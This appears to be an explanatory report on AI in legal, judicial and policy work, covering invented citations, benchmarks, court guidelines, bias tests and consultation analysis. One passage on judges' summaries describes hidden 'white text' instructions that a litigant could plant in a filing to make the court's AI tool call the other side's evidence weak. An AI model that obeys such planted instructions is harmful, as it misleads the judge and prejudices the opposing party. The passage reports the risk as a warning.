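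Finally, the model drafts the memo and attaches citations to its sentences. Invented cases usually enter at this stage. One of the five invented cases in *Ayinde*, *El Gendi v Camden*, had a real High Court reference number that belonged to a dispute about a charity's business rates, so checking only that the number existed would not have caught the error. A model can also invent quotations from real cases, as a lawyer's AI tool did in a federal appeal reported in *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026).

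### How accurate the tools are

In the best-known test of commercial legal research tools, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford found that products using retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) still quotes these figures, but they come from tests of 2024 products and shouldn't be applied to products on sale today.

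A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 questions of US law to three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT and a group of lawyers. Accuracy made up half of the score. All four AI products beat the lawyers, according to *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds*, though they struggled with questions that spanned several jurisdictions. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the four products finished within four points of each other, so the specialist products had at most a small advantage over ChatGPT on these questions. However, Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) points out that key companies did not take part and that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results published. Because vendors could withdraw their results, the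 test probably makes the market look better than it is.

By autumn 2026, the leading models had similar scores on tests made of separate legal reasoning tasks. In Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology*, which ranks models on a public collection of such tasks, Claude Fable 5 came first on 1 October with 88.56%, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 88.30%. Gemini 4 Argon did far worse on Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1*, dated 19 November 2026, where it had to finish whole pieces of work. It ranked first but fully passed only 27.08% of the tasks.

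That test has 120 unpublished tasks, written by Harvey. In each, an agent works through a folder of files and produces legal documents. Two language models mark the result against a list of criteria, and a task passes only if it meets every one. Gemini met 96.3% of the individual criteria. The two figures are compatible because the chance of missing at least one criterion grows with the number of criteria. If a model meets each criterion with probability *p*, independently of the others, it meets all *n* of them with probability *p*ⁿ. For 35 criteria, 0.963³⁵ is about 0.27. At the same rate, roughly three in ten memos that make ten points would contain a mistake. Real mistakes aren't independent, but a reviewer should still expect a mostly correct memo to contain an error.

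Vals AI switched off internet access, so the test measures analysis of supplied files and not legal search. No lawyers attempted the tasks for comparison, and a good associate might also miss one criterion in thirty-five. The test has only 120 tasks, so the standard error on the top score is about four percentage points, too large to distinguish Gemini's score from those of the next few models.

The way a wrong answer is written also affects the person checking it. Descrybe's *AI Built for Law Outperforms ChatGPT, Claude, and Gemini* (2026) reports a test of 200 American bar exam questions, on which ChatGPT 5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each got between 13 and 23 wrong. Of their 52 wrong answers, 49 came with assertive, well-organised reasoning and no hint of doubt. Descrybe ran the test itself and sells a rival product, which it says answered every question correctly. That claim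 needs independent confirmation, but the finding about tone is easier to believe.

In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) found that models predict missing contract terms much better than lawyers do. They hid a negotiated term in signed contracts and asked readers to predict it from the rest. Lay readers were right about half the time (twice the rate expected by chance), experienced lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal. When it was unusual, they were right only about 60% of the time, though still more often than any human group. A lawyer using a model should therefore be most careful where a document departs from the standard form, because disputes often start there.

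### The randomised trial by Schwarcz and colleagues

Benchmarks do not show whether people do better work with AI tools. Daniel Schwarcz and colleagues at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan tested this in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025). They gave 127 upper-level law students six tasks. *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (Barry et al., 2024), the trial's public registration, describes these as work that a junior associate normally does. For each task, the researchers randomly assigned students to use Vincent AI (a RAG product from the company vLex), OpenAI's o1-preview (an early model that reasons in steps before answering), or no AI. Random assignment matters because lawyers who choose to use AI may already be faster or more careful than those who don't.

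Michigan Law Quadrangle (2025) reports that both tools made the students significantly faster, and that their work on four of the six tasks was "considerably better" than that of students without AI. Productivity rose on five of the six tasks, by 38% to 115% with Vincent AI and by 34% to 140% with o1-preview. The gain in quality was new. *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) found in an earlier trial that law students using GPT-4 worked much faster, but that the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

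The trial is good evidence that assistance can improve legal work as well as speed it up. It is weaker evidence of how much a government legal department would gain in 2026, because the participants were students and far stronger models have replaced both tools. Average marks are also a poor measure of rare but serious errors, because a grader might take only a few points off an otherwise excellent memo for one invented case, while a court may throw out the whole argument. The High Court struck out the grounds of appeal of a former solicitor, Bandla, who had cited 25 cases that did not exist.

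### The duty to verify

In *Ayinde*, the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for legal research have a professional duty to check the results against authoritative sources before they advise a client or address a court. It named the government's legislation database, the National Archives' collection of judgments, the official Law Reports and the databases of reputable publishers. Lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research have the same duty, just as they are responsible for the work of a trainee.

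Nobody established how the false cases got into the *Ayinde* claim. The barrister, Sarah Forey, denied using AI tools, although she later said she might have relied on AI summaries in search results without realising what they were. The judges thought she had either deliberately cited fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt of court. They referred her to her regulator but chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was very junior and there were questions about her supervision.

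Forey's instructing solicitor had never routinely checked barristers' citations. When the council wrote that it could not find the cases, the law centre sent a reply, which Forey had drafted, calling the errors "cosmetic". An earlier judge had ordered Forey and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each, and the High Court referred the solicitor to his regulator as well.

In the companion case, *Al-Haroun*, a client claiming £89.4 million did the legal research himself using AI tools, and his solicitor copied it into a witness statement without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that do not exist, including one attributed to the judge hearing the application. Many of the other cases did not contain the words quoted from them or did not support the point for which they were cited.

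*AI Hallucination Cases*, a public list kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin, gives some idea of how often courts catch such errors. It records decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on AI-invented material, along with a few where AI use was only alleged. Vaquill AI, a legal data company, reports that the list had 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them American. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of the American cases and lawyers for 587. American cases involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025, and to 361 in the first nine months or so of 2026.

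eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025) put the overall count at 149 in June 2025 and 690 that December. By 17 May 2026 it had reached 1,455. The count therefore grew by about three entries a day in the second half of 2025 and about five a day in 2026, with no further acceleration between May and October. These figures do not give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Many entries record only a warning.

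In *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026), the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October. The blog post *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor also cited a non-existent precedent. The newspaper understood that the precedent came from an AI answer in an internet search. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) reports that judges' orders have also contained invented material, including an order by a federal judge in Mississippi.

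An organisation cannot solve this by banning public chatbots. Most of the American entries involving lawyers do not name the tool, but Vaquill AI counted roughly 30 to 40 that name a product sold to lawyers. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeal, the lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, part of the Westlaw research service. This is apparently the case with made-up quotations in Saxena's report.

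### Why a model's confirmation is not a check

In *Mavundla v MEC*, a South African case of January 2025, Judge E. Bezuidenhout could not verify the authorities in an application for leave to appeal. Of the nine cases cited, only two existed, and one of those had the wrong citation. ITWeb reports that the judge entered the citation of one of the missing cases, *Pieterse*, into ChatGPT, which wrongly replied that the case existed and was relevant to the issue for which the lawyers had cited it. ChatGPT also confirmed another case that the court could not find, and named the judge who had supposedly decided it. Bezuidenhout ordered the attorneys to pay the costs of the extra hearings themselves.

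This was a brief test of a chatbot that newer versions have since replaced, and a current one with web search might well have reported that it found nothing. But the objection to using a chatbot as a check applies to any version that answers from its training alone. The same process that can produce a false citation also produces the "yes", so a model that has invented a plausible case name is likely to confirm it too. A check has to give a different result if the case does not exist, as searching a database of judgments does.

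Lawyers have made this mistake with serious consequences. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that first drew wide attention to the problem, the court ordered a lawyer to produce the cases he had cited. He asked ChatGPT to summarise them and filed the result. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) describes the more recent *Flycatcher* case, in which a lawyer put a brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases in the brief did not exist. The lawyer was warned but filed more false citations. The judge then entered a default judgment against his client and later ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $40,000 in fees and costs.

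Careful prompting does not remove the need to check an AI tool's answers. A British tax tribunal suggested asking the tool not to answer when unsure and to set out the weaknesses of the user's case. In *Ayinde*, the High Court disagreed that this would materially reduce the risk of error.

Asking a second model is more useful than asking the same one again, at least for questions of reasoning. Descrybe's test results partly support cross-checking between models, although Descrybe concluded that it is unreliable. Of the 200 questions, 40 were missed by at least one of the three general models, and only one was missed by all three. Comparing the models' answers would therefore have flagged at least 39 of the 40. It would not have shown which answer was right, and these were multiple-choice questions with all the facts supplied. A researcher can confirm in a minute that a case exists by opening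 it, so there is little reason to compare models' answers on that question.

An agent can do that lookup if it has the right tool. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit where Hicks works, offers a connector that lets AI assistants search CourtListener, its free database of court records. The lawyer should then ask for the link and open the judgment.

### Checking a memo with ten citations

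Suppose the agent writes in a memo to the council lawyer that the council must house the applicant during the review. The memo cites section 188(3) and nine judgments, numbered 1 to 9, and contains four quotations. The memo, its faults and the times below are hypothetical.

| Check | Time | What the lawyer finds |
|---|---|---|
| List each citation with the point it is meant to support | 5 min | Ten citations, four quotations |
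| Look up every citation and match the name, court and date | 10 × 1 min | Judgment 4's number opens a case about business rates |
| Search the judgments for the quoted words | 4 × 2 min | One quotation, from judgment 6, is not there |
| Read each cited passage and the text around it | 9 × 6 min | The Act has "may", not "must"; judgment 7 is about section 188(1) |
| Check that each remaining authority is still good law | 8 × 3 min | The Court of Appeal overturned judgment 2 |
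| Search afresh for contrary authority | 25 min | A recent decision upholds a council's refusal |
| Correct the memo and record the checks | 15 min | Six judgments and the Act remain, plus the new decision |

The total is 141 minutes. The agent therefore saves more than two and a half hours on a memo that would have taken the lawyer five hours unaided, but only nine minutes on one that would have taken two and a half hours.

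In England, the National Archives' databases are free to search. For American cases, CourtListener's free Citation Lookup checks one citation at a time, and a version for developers checks a whole brief against more than 18 million citations. A failed search does not quite prove that a case is invented, because every database has gaps. The lawyer should then search for the parties' names in a second source. If that also fails, the lawyer should remove the citation and any statement that rests on it alone. To find overturned cases, Hicks recommends a commercial citator, a service that tracks how later courts have treated a decision. The Free Law Project is still building a free one.

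The lookup has to cover all ten citations. If one of them is invented, a reviewer who picks three at random will miss it 70% of the time. Correcting only the errors someone else points out can also miss some. In *Lacey v State Farm*, a 2025 case in California, a judge queried two citations, and the lawyers removed them and refiled the brief with about half a dozen other AI errors still in it.

The search for contrary authority should start from a textbook or the statute, without the agent's list of cases, because repeating the agent's query will tend to miss what the agent missed. A second person could do this search if the decision is important. It also helps to search for the opposite conclusion, in this case that a council may refuse to house someone during a review.

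Software could do most of the first three checks by opening each judgment and showing the passage beside the memo's claim. That would save at most 23 of the 141 minutes, because the lawyer spends most of the time reading and looking for what the memo left out. A lawyer with less time should start with the Act, since section 188(3) takes one minute to read and shows that the memo's conclusion is wrong.

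## Helping judges prepare and write

Judges use AI for six main tasks, each closer to the decision than the last: building a chronology, summarising documents, preparing questions for a hearing, researching the law, testing a provisional view and drafting reasons. Daniel Wu of the Washington Post reports in *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for hearings* that Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas, uses it for most of them. Before a hearing, he uploads the court filings to an AI tool, which produces a timeline and a list of the parties' claims. He may then ask it for questions to put to a lawyer. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has the tool draft the ruling after he has decided the case. The lawyers can correct a wrong date in the timeline at the hearing, but they don't see the ruling until he issues it.

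### The survey of federal judges

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active US federal judges in the courts studied. Of the 112 judges who replied, just over 60% had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. About 22% used one daily or weekly, and 38% had never used any.

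Most of this use was for preparation rather than for deciding cases. Thirty per cent of the judges used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Only two judges used it to draft documents filed in cases, such as orders and opinions. Five used it to "inform decisions" and two to "make decisions". The questionnaire did not explain either phrase, so these answers do not show that two federal judges let software decide their cases.

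The response rate was 22.3%, which makes the headline figure uncertain. The researchers give a margin of error of about nine percentage points, but this covers only chance variation in which judges were sampled, not bias from which judges chose to reply. The share of AI users in the sample would be 14% if none of the 390 judges who did not reply used AI, and 91% if all of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but judges who are interested in AI may well have been more likely to reply, and judges who use it quietly may have been less likely to. Only six appeals judges replied, which is too few to draw conclusions about appeals courts.

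Fifteen judges gave conflicting answers, ticking "I don't use AI in my work" after earlier reporting that they used one of the tools. Some may not think of the AI features in Westlaw, a research service they have used for years, as AI. The judges reported more use by their staff than by themselves (40% for legal research), and several said they didn't know what their staff did with AI.

### Chronologies, summaries and questions

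Rodriguez told Wu that his law clerks would need between 30 minutes and an hour to build a chronology that the tool produces at once. Checking the chronology uses some of the time saved. If it has 20 entries with page references and each takes a minute to compare with the filings, the clerk still saves between 10 and 40 minutes.

Summaries are harder to check because the judge has to look for what is missing. One judge in the survey had heard from a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. Searching the transcript for that witness would reveal the mistake, but a summary that leaves out a real witness's one helpful answer gives the judge no sign that anything is missing.

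In September 2026, Quebec's four main courts published joint guidelines, *Lignes directrices sur l’utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (Cour supérieure du Québec, 2026). Vernier (2026) explains in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »* that judges may use AI only for descriptive selection, which reproduces who said what and in what order, and not for normative selection, which determines what is relevant or credible.

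The distinction makes sense for short extracts but is hard to maintain for long documents. A two-page summary of a 300-page transcript leaves out more than 99% of it, and choosing what to leave out means judging what is relevant. An index that lists every witness, topic and page comes much closer to pure description. Judges in England and Wales must read the underlying documents anyway, so an index, which helps them find a passage again, is probably also more useful to them than a summary.

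The parties write many of the documents that a judge uploads to an AI tool, and each side wants to win the case. Guidance from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary warns judges about "white text", hidden instructions in white letters on a white background, which software reads but people don't see. A litigant could use white text to tell the tool to describe the other side's evidence as weak. Quebec's guidelines contain a similar warning.

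Preparing questions for a hearing is one of the safer uses, because the parties hear the questions and can answer them. Suppose that in the burglary case the defendant relies on a till receipt timed at 21:30, and the tool suggests asking whether the shop had reset its clock for summer time. If the judge asks this in court, the defence can call the shopkeeper. The defendant has no chance to answer if she rejects the alibi for this reason without raising it. For this reason, Quebec's guidelines tell judges not to ask AI for outside information or analysis that could influence a decision unless the parties have been able to argue about it. The judge should still write her own questions first, or the tool's list may determine what the hearing covers.

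### Research and provisional views

A judge who researches the law with AI must check citations as carefully as a lawyer does. A judge surveyed by Jaitley and colleagues described a clerk who, after finishing a memo, was curious and asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. Ten of the 11 cases it cited were fake. The judge did not know which tool the clerk had used, so the story shows little about the products that courts buy.

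Unlike the council lawyer with her memo, a judge hears from parties who each have a reason to find the authorities that the other has left out. The judge loses this advantage when one side has no lawyer, and then needs to search independently for cases that favour that side.

Some judges ask for more than a list of cases. Christopher Patterson, a chief judge in Florida, told Wu that his court uses its tool to analyse the law based on the parties' pleadings, and that the output states whether good law supports a claim. This is much closer to adjudication than a search is, because whether the law supports a claim may be the only question a judge has to decide on a motion to dismiss it.

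The wording of a request can also favour one side. In an age discrimination case, Rodriguez said, he would upload all the evidence and ask the tool to identify statements that appear discriminatory. That request will find evidence that helps the employee. To see the defence equally well, he would also need to ask for statements suggesting that the employer had some other reason for its actions. Asking for the weaknesses in a plaintiff's argument is one-sided in the same way.

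AI is probably more useful for testing a view that the judge has already formed. She can write her provisional result and main reasons, then ask for the strongest objections, with page numbers for the supporting passages. Quebec's guidelines rule this out, because they exclude AI from substantive legal reasoning and from analysing the facts. Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the guidelines but thinks they waste the technology's main strength, spotting inconsistencies (Vernier (2026), in *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*).

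He has a point when the judge can check the result for herself. If a tool reports that a witness said 21:40 in a statement and 22:10 in court, the judge can check both pages in a minute. A report that the witness is unreliable gives her no specific passage to check.

### Where courts draw the line

Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026) reports that the Canadian Judicial Council introduced three categories of AI use on 20 October 2026: permitted, limited and prohibited. Spotting inconsistencies in evidence is a limited use, so a judge may use AI for it but must verify the result independently.

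In England and Wales, the October 2025 guidance advises individual judges. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), published on 9 October, covers how the courts adopt and oversee AI tools. Legal Cheek's *Judiciary gives AI cautious thumbs-up (but draws line at robot judges)* (2026) quotes the statement's central rule, that AI must not determine the outcome of a case or "displace judicial reasoning, analysis or discretion".

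| Use | Quebec's courts | Canadian Judicial Council | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronology | From facts already identified | Permitted for undisputed facts | Courts have tested it in pilots |
| Summary | Strictly descriptive only | Permitted if the judge checks it | Potentially useful if the judge checks it |
| Inconsistencies in evidence | Apparently excluded as analysis of the facts | Limited | AI may not displace the judge's assessment of evidence |
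| Legal research | Searches within sources the judge supplies | Limited for ranges of sentences or damages | Not recommended for finding new law |
| Improving the judge's own text | Allowed, but not for draft judgments | Permitted | AI may suggest how to anonymise a finished judgment |
| Reasons and outcome | Excluded | Prohibited for questions of law or fact, credibility, guilt and sentence | AI may not determine the outcome or displace reasoning |

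All three sets of rules leave the outcome to the judge, as does the US federal judiciary's interim guidance of July 2025, which cautions against delegating core judicial functions to AI. The three sets differ most on the tasks just before the decision. Federally appointed judges in Quebec come under both Canadian documents, which are not fully consistent. The Canadian Judicial Council allows AI translation of preliminary reasons if the judge verifies it independently, while Quebec's guidelines forbid judges to put a draft judgment into a public tool. A judge of Quebec's Superior Court who follows the stricter document will satisfy both.

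Quebec judges may use AI to revise their own text, but because they may not enter drafts, this permission covers a letter or a speech and not the text that takes them longest to write. The reason for the ban is partly practical. Global News' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* reports that the courts have no approved and secure AI tool of their own, so judges who want one must use public products. The courts called the guidelines recommendations when they announced them (Cour supérieure du Québec's *Utilisation de l’intelligence artificielle générative par les juges* (2026)). The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that several judges were already using AI tools on their own in 2024, before there were rules.

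England and Wales gives judges approved AI tools. Scottish Legal News' *England* reports that these tools must keep data in the United Kingdom and have web access disabled. These requirements protect confidential files and prevent the tools from bringing in outside facts. But a model that cannot look anything up answers legal questions from its training and may invent cases. A judge shouldn't use such a tool to research the law unless the court has connected it to a database of judgments.

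The October 2025 guidance advises against using AI for legal analysis because public chatbots "do not produce convincing analysis or reasoning". Better models could remove that reason, but they would not affect the rule in the position statement.

These rules do little to inform the parties about how a judge used AI. The Canadian Judicial Council considers that a judge's individual use of AI generally needs no disclosure, and judges in England and Wales are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work. Unlike the textbooks that judges read without announcing it, an AI summary of the evidence is written about the case at hand. Courts could at least keep that summary with the file, so that an appeal court can examine it if a party shows that the judgment overlooked something.

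### Drafting reasons after the decision

Rodriguez, Patterson and Samantha Jessner, a judge at the Los Angeles court that is piloting an AI tool, told Wu that they decide how to rule before asking for a draft. They then edit the draft much as they would edit a template for a routine order. Patterson said that starting from a draft always takes less time than starting from nothing.

Sir Colin Birss, who issued the position statement for England and Wales, made a similar defence in 2023, when he became the first judge there known to have used ChatGPT for part of a judgment. He called it "jolly useful" and said he had been about to write the passage himself, knew what it should contain and could recognise an acceptable answer. In Colombia, a judge put questions to ChatGPT in a case about an autistic child's medical costs and copied the answers into his ruling. The Constitutional Court found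 no breach of due process in its judgment T-323 of 2024, because he had reached his decision and the grounds for it before he consulted the chatbot.

The opposing view is that writing the reasons is part of deciding, because a judge who tries to explain why she believed one witness and not another may find that she can't justify her conclusion. Quebec's guidelines exclude AI from drafting any part of a decision's analysis. One judge in the survey worried about the "risk of not deep thinking through important decisions", and another thought that judges and clerks who get easy answers would lose their ability to analyse.

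Supporters can reply that American law clerks have drafted opinions for generations, and few people conclude that the judges who sign them did not decide the cases. The comparison is fair up to a point, but a clerk who can't justify a decision can go back and tell the judge so, while a language model will nearly always produce some justification. The comparison with a template is also limited. A template works for extending a deadline because the reasons are much the same in every case, but the reasons for disbelieving an alibi depend on the facts of that case.

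The disagreement depends partly on how often judges change their minds while writing, which courts could measure. If judges who write their own reasons abandoned their provisional result in 3% of cases, and judges who edit an AI draft did so in 1%, the drafting method would change the result in about ten of every 500 rulings. A court would need roughly 760 rulings in each group to detect a difference of that size reliably (with 80% power), so a single judge's impression that drafting makes no difference is very weak evidence.

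Until somebody has measured this, courts should base their use of AI on the kind of ruling. Having AI draft an uncontested procedural order carries little risk. When a case depends on disputed facts or someone's liberty is at stake, the judge should write the findings and the reasons for them herself, and use AI, if at all, only on the finished text.

New Law Journal's *Chancellor sets out AI use on the Bench* (2026) reports one such use, described by Birss. The judge prepares the judgment in the normal way, and the tool then suggests changes to make it anonymous, which the judge can accept or ignore. Even light editing needs care. Deccan Herald's *Justice in the time of algorithms*, an article on the AI policy of the Gujarat High Court in India, points to studies in which language models improved a text's tone but lost substance or meaning. In a criminal judgment, "I am not sure that he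 entered the house" is enough to acquit. A model might change this to "he did not enter the house", a positive finding that the judge never made, which could matter if the householder later sues the defendant.

### False citations in judges' orders

In 2025, two US federal judges issued rulings with errors that came from AI. Julien Neals in New Jersey was hearing a securities class action, and Henry Wingate in Mississippi was hearing a challenge to the state education board's teaching policies. Wu reports that the rulings cited cases that did not exist, misdescribed a plaintiff's allegations and attributed false quotes to plaintiffs. The judges hastily corrected the errors after lawyers in the cases pointed them out. They blamed an intern and a clerk who had used AI. Neals then adopted a written policy banning generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers.

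Both judges were personally responsible for every word, but the errors still occurred. An opponent or a judge can catch a lawyer's false citation before it does any harm, but a court order containing one takes effect at once, and the losing party has to notice the error. People without lawyers, or whose lawyers can't afford to check the court's citations, may never notice it.

La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec judge's decision referred to case law that did not exist, according to Global News. The judge may have used AI, but the report did not establish this.

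In the survey of American judges by Jaitley and colleagues, 24% had no official policy on AI use in their chambers, and another 18% discouraged it without formally prohibiting it. Nearly half said their court's administration had offered no training. A ban like the one Neals adopted is clear, but it can't stop a judge from copying a false case from a party's brief. It is safer to have someone other than the drafter look up every authority cited in an order, whatever its source, before the judge signs it.

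### Experiments with models as judges

None of the rules in the table lets a model recommend who should win. But the Canadian Judicial Council lets judges use AI to identify a range of sentences or damages, and a range such as "18 to 26 months" is close to a recommendation. Experiments in which models act as judges show what such a recommendation may contain.

The best-known experiment is by Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago, who in 2025 gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war-crimes case. Other researchers had already given the same case to 31 US federal judges. Both experiments varied whether precedent favoured the defendant and whether he was a sympathetic figure. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy, while the judges did roughly the opposite. Neither approach is obviously better, because following precedent makes the law predictable, but sympathy sometimes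 helps a judge notice an unjust result. The experiment used only one case, and newer models have since replaced GPT-4o. Posner told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" with a technology known to hallucinate.

A good judge must also be open to argument without simply siding with the better advocate. Suttle and Lillis (2026) developed a way to measure this in language models in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*. They took 15 appeals that had divided the human judges, five each from the United States, from England and Wales, and from Ireland. They had some models write arguments of varying quality for each side and others decide the cases. The facts and law of each case stayed the same, so any change in the result came from the advocacy.

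Suppose a model finds for the tenant in 70% of runs when the tenant has the stronger advocate, and in 40% when the landlord does. The quality of the argument then makes a difference of 30 percentage points. A difference of zero would be bad, because a judge should be open to persuasion by the parties' arguments. But a model with a large difference favours whoever can afford the better lawyer. Suttle and Lillis also test whether a model's answer depends on which side's argument comes first. They have published their code and prompts, so a court could run these tests on its own tool. An individual judge can at least ask the same question twice with the arguments in the opposite order, and ignore the answer if it changes.

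Models may also respond to facts that should not matter. In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) took 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments and altered details such as the defendant's sex or ethnicity, or whether the court broadcast the trial online. They excluded cases in which the detail was legally relevant. They then tested 16 models in three ways on the resulting 177,100 versions of the facts.

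*Inconsistency* is the share of cases in which the model's answer changes when the irrelevant detail does. *Bias* is a change that consistently goes in one direction. To find it, the researchers compared versions of the same case using

ln(sentence + 1) = γ + α · detail + case effect + ε

Here the sentence is in months, γ is a constant, the case effect accounts for everything else about the case, and ε is random error. The coefficient α measures how much the altered detail changes the sentence. If α were 0.05, the detail would lengthen the sentence by about 5%, which is nearly two months on a three-year sentence. *Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that the model's sentences are further from the real ones for one group than for another. A model that gives men 100 months and women 200, when judges gave both 150, is biased but equally inaccurate for both groups.

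Hu and colleagues found all three problems across the models, with the strongest bias on demographic details. Models that predicted the real sentences more accurately tended to be more biased, possibly because the real sentences were biased and a model that imitates them well copies that bias. Accuracy against past decisions is therefore a poor test of whether a sentencing tool is fair. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results may not carry over to other legal systems. But neither size nor release date made a significant difference to fairness, so a court can't assume that a newer model is free of these problems.

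*Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026), a much smaller study by a high-school student, deserves less weight. Liu tested five models, usually running each prompt ten times. On average, a prestigious employer or an expert witness from a famous university swayed the models less than they sway people. But individual answers varied enormously. In a discrimination case in which only the employer's prestige changed, one model's awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. This variation is a practical problem for judges, because a judge who asks only once can't tell how unusual the answer is.

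An AI-generated sentencing range may influence a judge even if she distrusts it. Liu cites an experiment in which rolling rigged dice affected the sentences participants proposed for identical facts. A number from a tool that has apparently read the file is likely to have at least as much influence as the dice did. A judge who wants such a range should therefore write down her own provisional sentence before seeing it, and record her reason if she then changes it.

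## Drafting policies, regulations and consultation summaries

Unlike a sentencing error, which harms one defendant, an error in a regulation recurs in every case the regulation covers. Suppose the ministry drafting the jewellery regulation requires anyone who "acquires" used jewellery worth more than £50 in the course of business to record the seller's identity. The word "acquires" brings in charity shops, which receive jewellery as donations rather than buying it. The threshold determines whether a market trader with a tray of £20 rings must keep a register, and an exception for repairs would determine whether a watchmaker must. An official who later fines a charity shop has little left to decide, because the drafter has already decided that the rule covers every charity shop in the country. An agent that suggests "acquires" instead of "buys" may therefore influence the outcome of more cases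 than a judge hears in a year, even though it decides none of them itself.

### Gathering evidence

A policy team usually starts by collecting studies, statistics and earlier reviews. An agent can find and summarise these much faster than an official can, but it can also invent them, and a policy report, unlike a court filing, has no opposing lawyer to check its footnotes.

In 2025, Australia's employment department published a Deloitte report on the computer system that penalises jobseekers who miss their obligations. The department had agreed to pay the consulting firm about A$440,000 for it. Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report cited works his colleagues had never written. It also quoted a nonexistent passage from *Amato*, the court case in which the government had conceded that a Robodebt debt was unlawful. That October, Deloitte issued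 a corrected version with 127 references instead of 141, and disclosed in it that the team had used GPT-4o. The firm also repaid the last instalment of its fee, but did not publicly say whether the model had invented the sources.

The department said that the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. This may be true, but it is not very reassuring, because if references can be removed without affecting a conclusion, the conclusion was not based on them.

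Invented sources also gain credibility as other documents repeat them. A minister whose briefing cites a consultant's report would have to check the briefing's footnotes and then the report's to discover that the original study does not exist. This is easiest to stop when the report arrives. Before paying, a department can require consultants to supply a link or a copy for every source and have an official open them all, as lawyers must with the cases they cite.

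### Consult and the Scottish trial

The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, and some attract more than 100,000 responses. Traditionally, officials read some of the responses, agree on a list of themes, then read the rest and mark the themes in each one. Consult, a tool built by a government team called the Incubator for AI, follows much the same steps. It looks for themes across all the responses, officials edit and approve the list, and a language model then assigns themes to each response.

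Consult's first live trial was on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating cosmetic procedures such as botox. The consultation drew responses from 2,075 individuals and 132 organisations, according to the Scottish Government's *Regulation and licensing of non-surgical cosmetic procedures*. Four policy experts worked on the themes, and six reviewers then checked Consult's answer for every response, adding or removing themes where they disagreed (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, *Consult Evaluation*, 2025).

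They measured agreement with the F1 score, which for one response is

F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

Here TP is the number of themes that both Consult and the reviewer assigned, FP the number only Consult assigned, and FN the number only the reviewer assigned. If the reviewer marks themes A and C and Consult marks only A, the score is 2/3. The average across all responses was 0.76, and reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 60% of responses. Two human reviewers also disagreed fairly often in an earlier test, scoring 0.81 against each other and choosing identical themes 62% of the time.

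Makinson and colleagues call Consult's ranking of themes "near-identical" to the reviewers'. This is roughly right, but officials should be careful with it because the two rankings differ in the paper's own illustration. On the second question, Consult ranked theme A first with 318 mentions and theme B second with 277. The reviewers reversed the order, counting 250 for A and 329 for B. On four of the other five questions, one theme's rank differed by four or five places.

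Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) reports a larger test, in which 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 when compared with a single reviewer, while two reviewers scored 0.710 when compared with each other. The evaluation concludes that Consult performs at least as well as a human process. It found no difference in Consult's accuracy between responses from people with and without disabilities.

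The first conclusion doesn't follow, because the reviewers saw Consult's answer before giving their own. Reviewers changed 27% of the responses. If two reviewers each changed 27% at random, independently of each other, both would leave the same 53% unchanged, so each would agree with Consult more often (73%) than with the other reviewer. This would happen even if Consult's answers were mediocre. Automation bias would raise Consult's score further.

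*Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the UK government's announcement of another test, reports that Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison has a similar problem, because matching either of two answers is easier than matching one particular answer.

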